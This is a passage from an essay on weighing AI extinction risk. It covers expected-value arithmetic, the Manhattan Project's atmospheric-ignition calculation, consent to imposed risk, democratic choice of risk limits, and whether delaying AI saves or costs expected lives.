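
In September 2026, Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* complained that once extinction appears on one side of a risk calculation, almost any sacrifice on the other becomes tolerable. The article argued that the calculation should rest on probability, and that the severity of an outcome is little guide to how probable it is.

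A weighted rule that counts a finite number of deaths does not justify unlimited spending on tiny reductions in extinction risk. At the Department of Transportation's $13.2 million per life, eight billion deaths would be worth about $106 quadrillion. This stretches the figure far beyond its intended use, so it is only an illustration. A safety measure that reduced the probability of extinction by 1 in a million would be worth $106 billion. A reduction of 1 in a billion would be worth $106 million, and a reduction of 1 in a trillion would be worth $106,000, far too little to justify a government spending $10 billion on it.

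But the complaint does identify a weakness. An analyst who can't distinguish 1 in a million from 1 in a billion can't say whether the measure is worth $106 billion or a thousandth of that. The mathematician Timothy Gowers gives an example in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). If mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million expected lives. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on the 0.1%. If they reduced the probability by 1 in a billion, they would save about eight expected lives.

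The article's model of good practice is the Manhattan Project. In 1942, physicists worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and they calculated that it could not. But according to Kent, their report mentioned a "distant probability" that the reaction might be more complicated than they had assumed, and recommended further work. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly said later that he would have stopped the bomb tests if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million. With about 2.3 billion people alive at the time, that limit would have allowed about 7,000 expected deaths. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought that Compton had made up the number and that it was far too high.

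The physicists could at least argue from established laws that the disaster was impossible. AI developers have no comparable theory, so their claims of safety also need extraordinary evidence.

### Consent and the cost of waiting

Nobody has asked the eight billion people exposed to AI risk whether they accept it. Russell made this objection to Whitworth, asking who gave people who want AI built as fast as possible the right to risk extinction "without asking us". A patient can agree to an operation with a 5% chance of death because she bears the risk and gets the benefit. With AI, a company's investors might receive much of the benefit while people in every country bear the risk. If AI caused human extinction, the company could not compensate them.

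On this view, benefits to some people cannot override the right of others not to face a serious risk of death, so some limit must apply however useful the system is. Russell seems to have such a limit in mind in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, where he calls for "absolute non-negotiable preconditions" before release and compares them with the rules for planes and medicines. The comparison with medicines only partly supports him. Regulators may approve a cancer drug that kills one patient in a hundred if it saves many more, but each patient can refuse the drug.

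The argument from consent doesn't determine what the limit should be. Every driver imposes a small risk of death on pedestrians who never agreed to it, and a society that allowed no such risks would have to ban cars. Somebody therefore has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and Khlaaf and West argue that democratic institutions should. They cite Starr's view that in a democracy, technologists should estimate the risks but leave the decision to others.

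Jones told SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, that AI entrepreneurs may also tolerate more risk than the average person. In his model, poor people have more reason than rich people to accept a risk in return for growth, because extra income improves their lives more. If only rich countries chose a strict limit, they could therefore deprive poor people of benefits without consulting them.

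The main reply to the argument from consent is that delay causes deaths. If a system would save a million people a year, those who die while a regulator waits for better evidence haven't consented to the delay. Many people think killing someone is worse than failing to save them, which would justify some delay even if it caused more deaths than it prevented. But few would say that the people who die waiting don't count at all.

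When only present lives count, a year's delay that results in a million deaths is worthwhile if it reduces the total probability of extinction by more than 1.25 in 10,000. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* assumes that delaying superintelligent AI by a year would reduce the risk from AI by about 1% and add only 0.0001% from natural dangers. If that 1% means one percentage point of extinction risk, the delay would save 80 million expected lives, 80 times as many as would be lost.

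A delay that reduced the probability by only 1 in 100,000 would save 80,000 expected lives and lose a million. Delay might even increase the risk. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* mentions the argument that faster technological progress can make people safer by bringing safety measures sooner. Whether waiting saves lives overall therefore depends on what developers and governments do with the time. A year's delay could easily save more expected lives than it loses if researchers use it to learn to test dangerous systems reliably, but not if everyone just waits.
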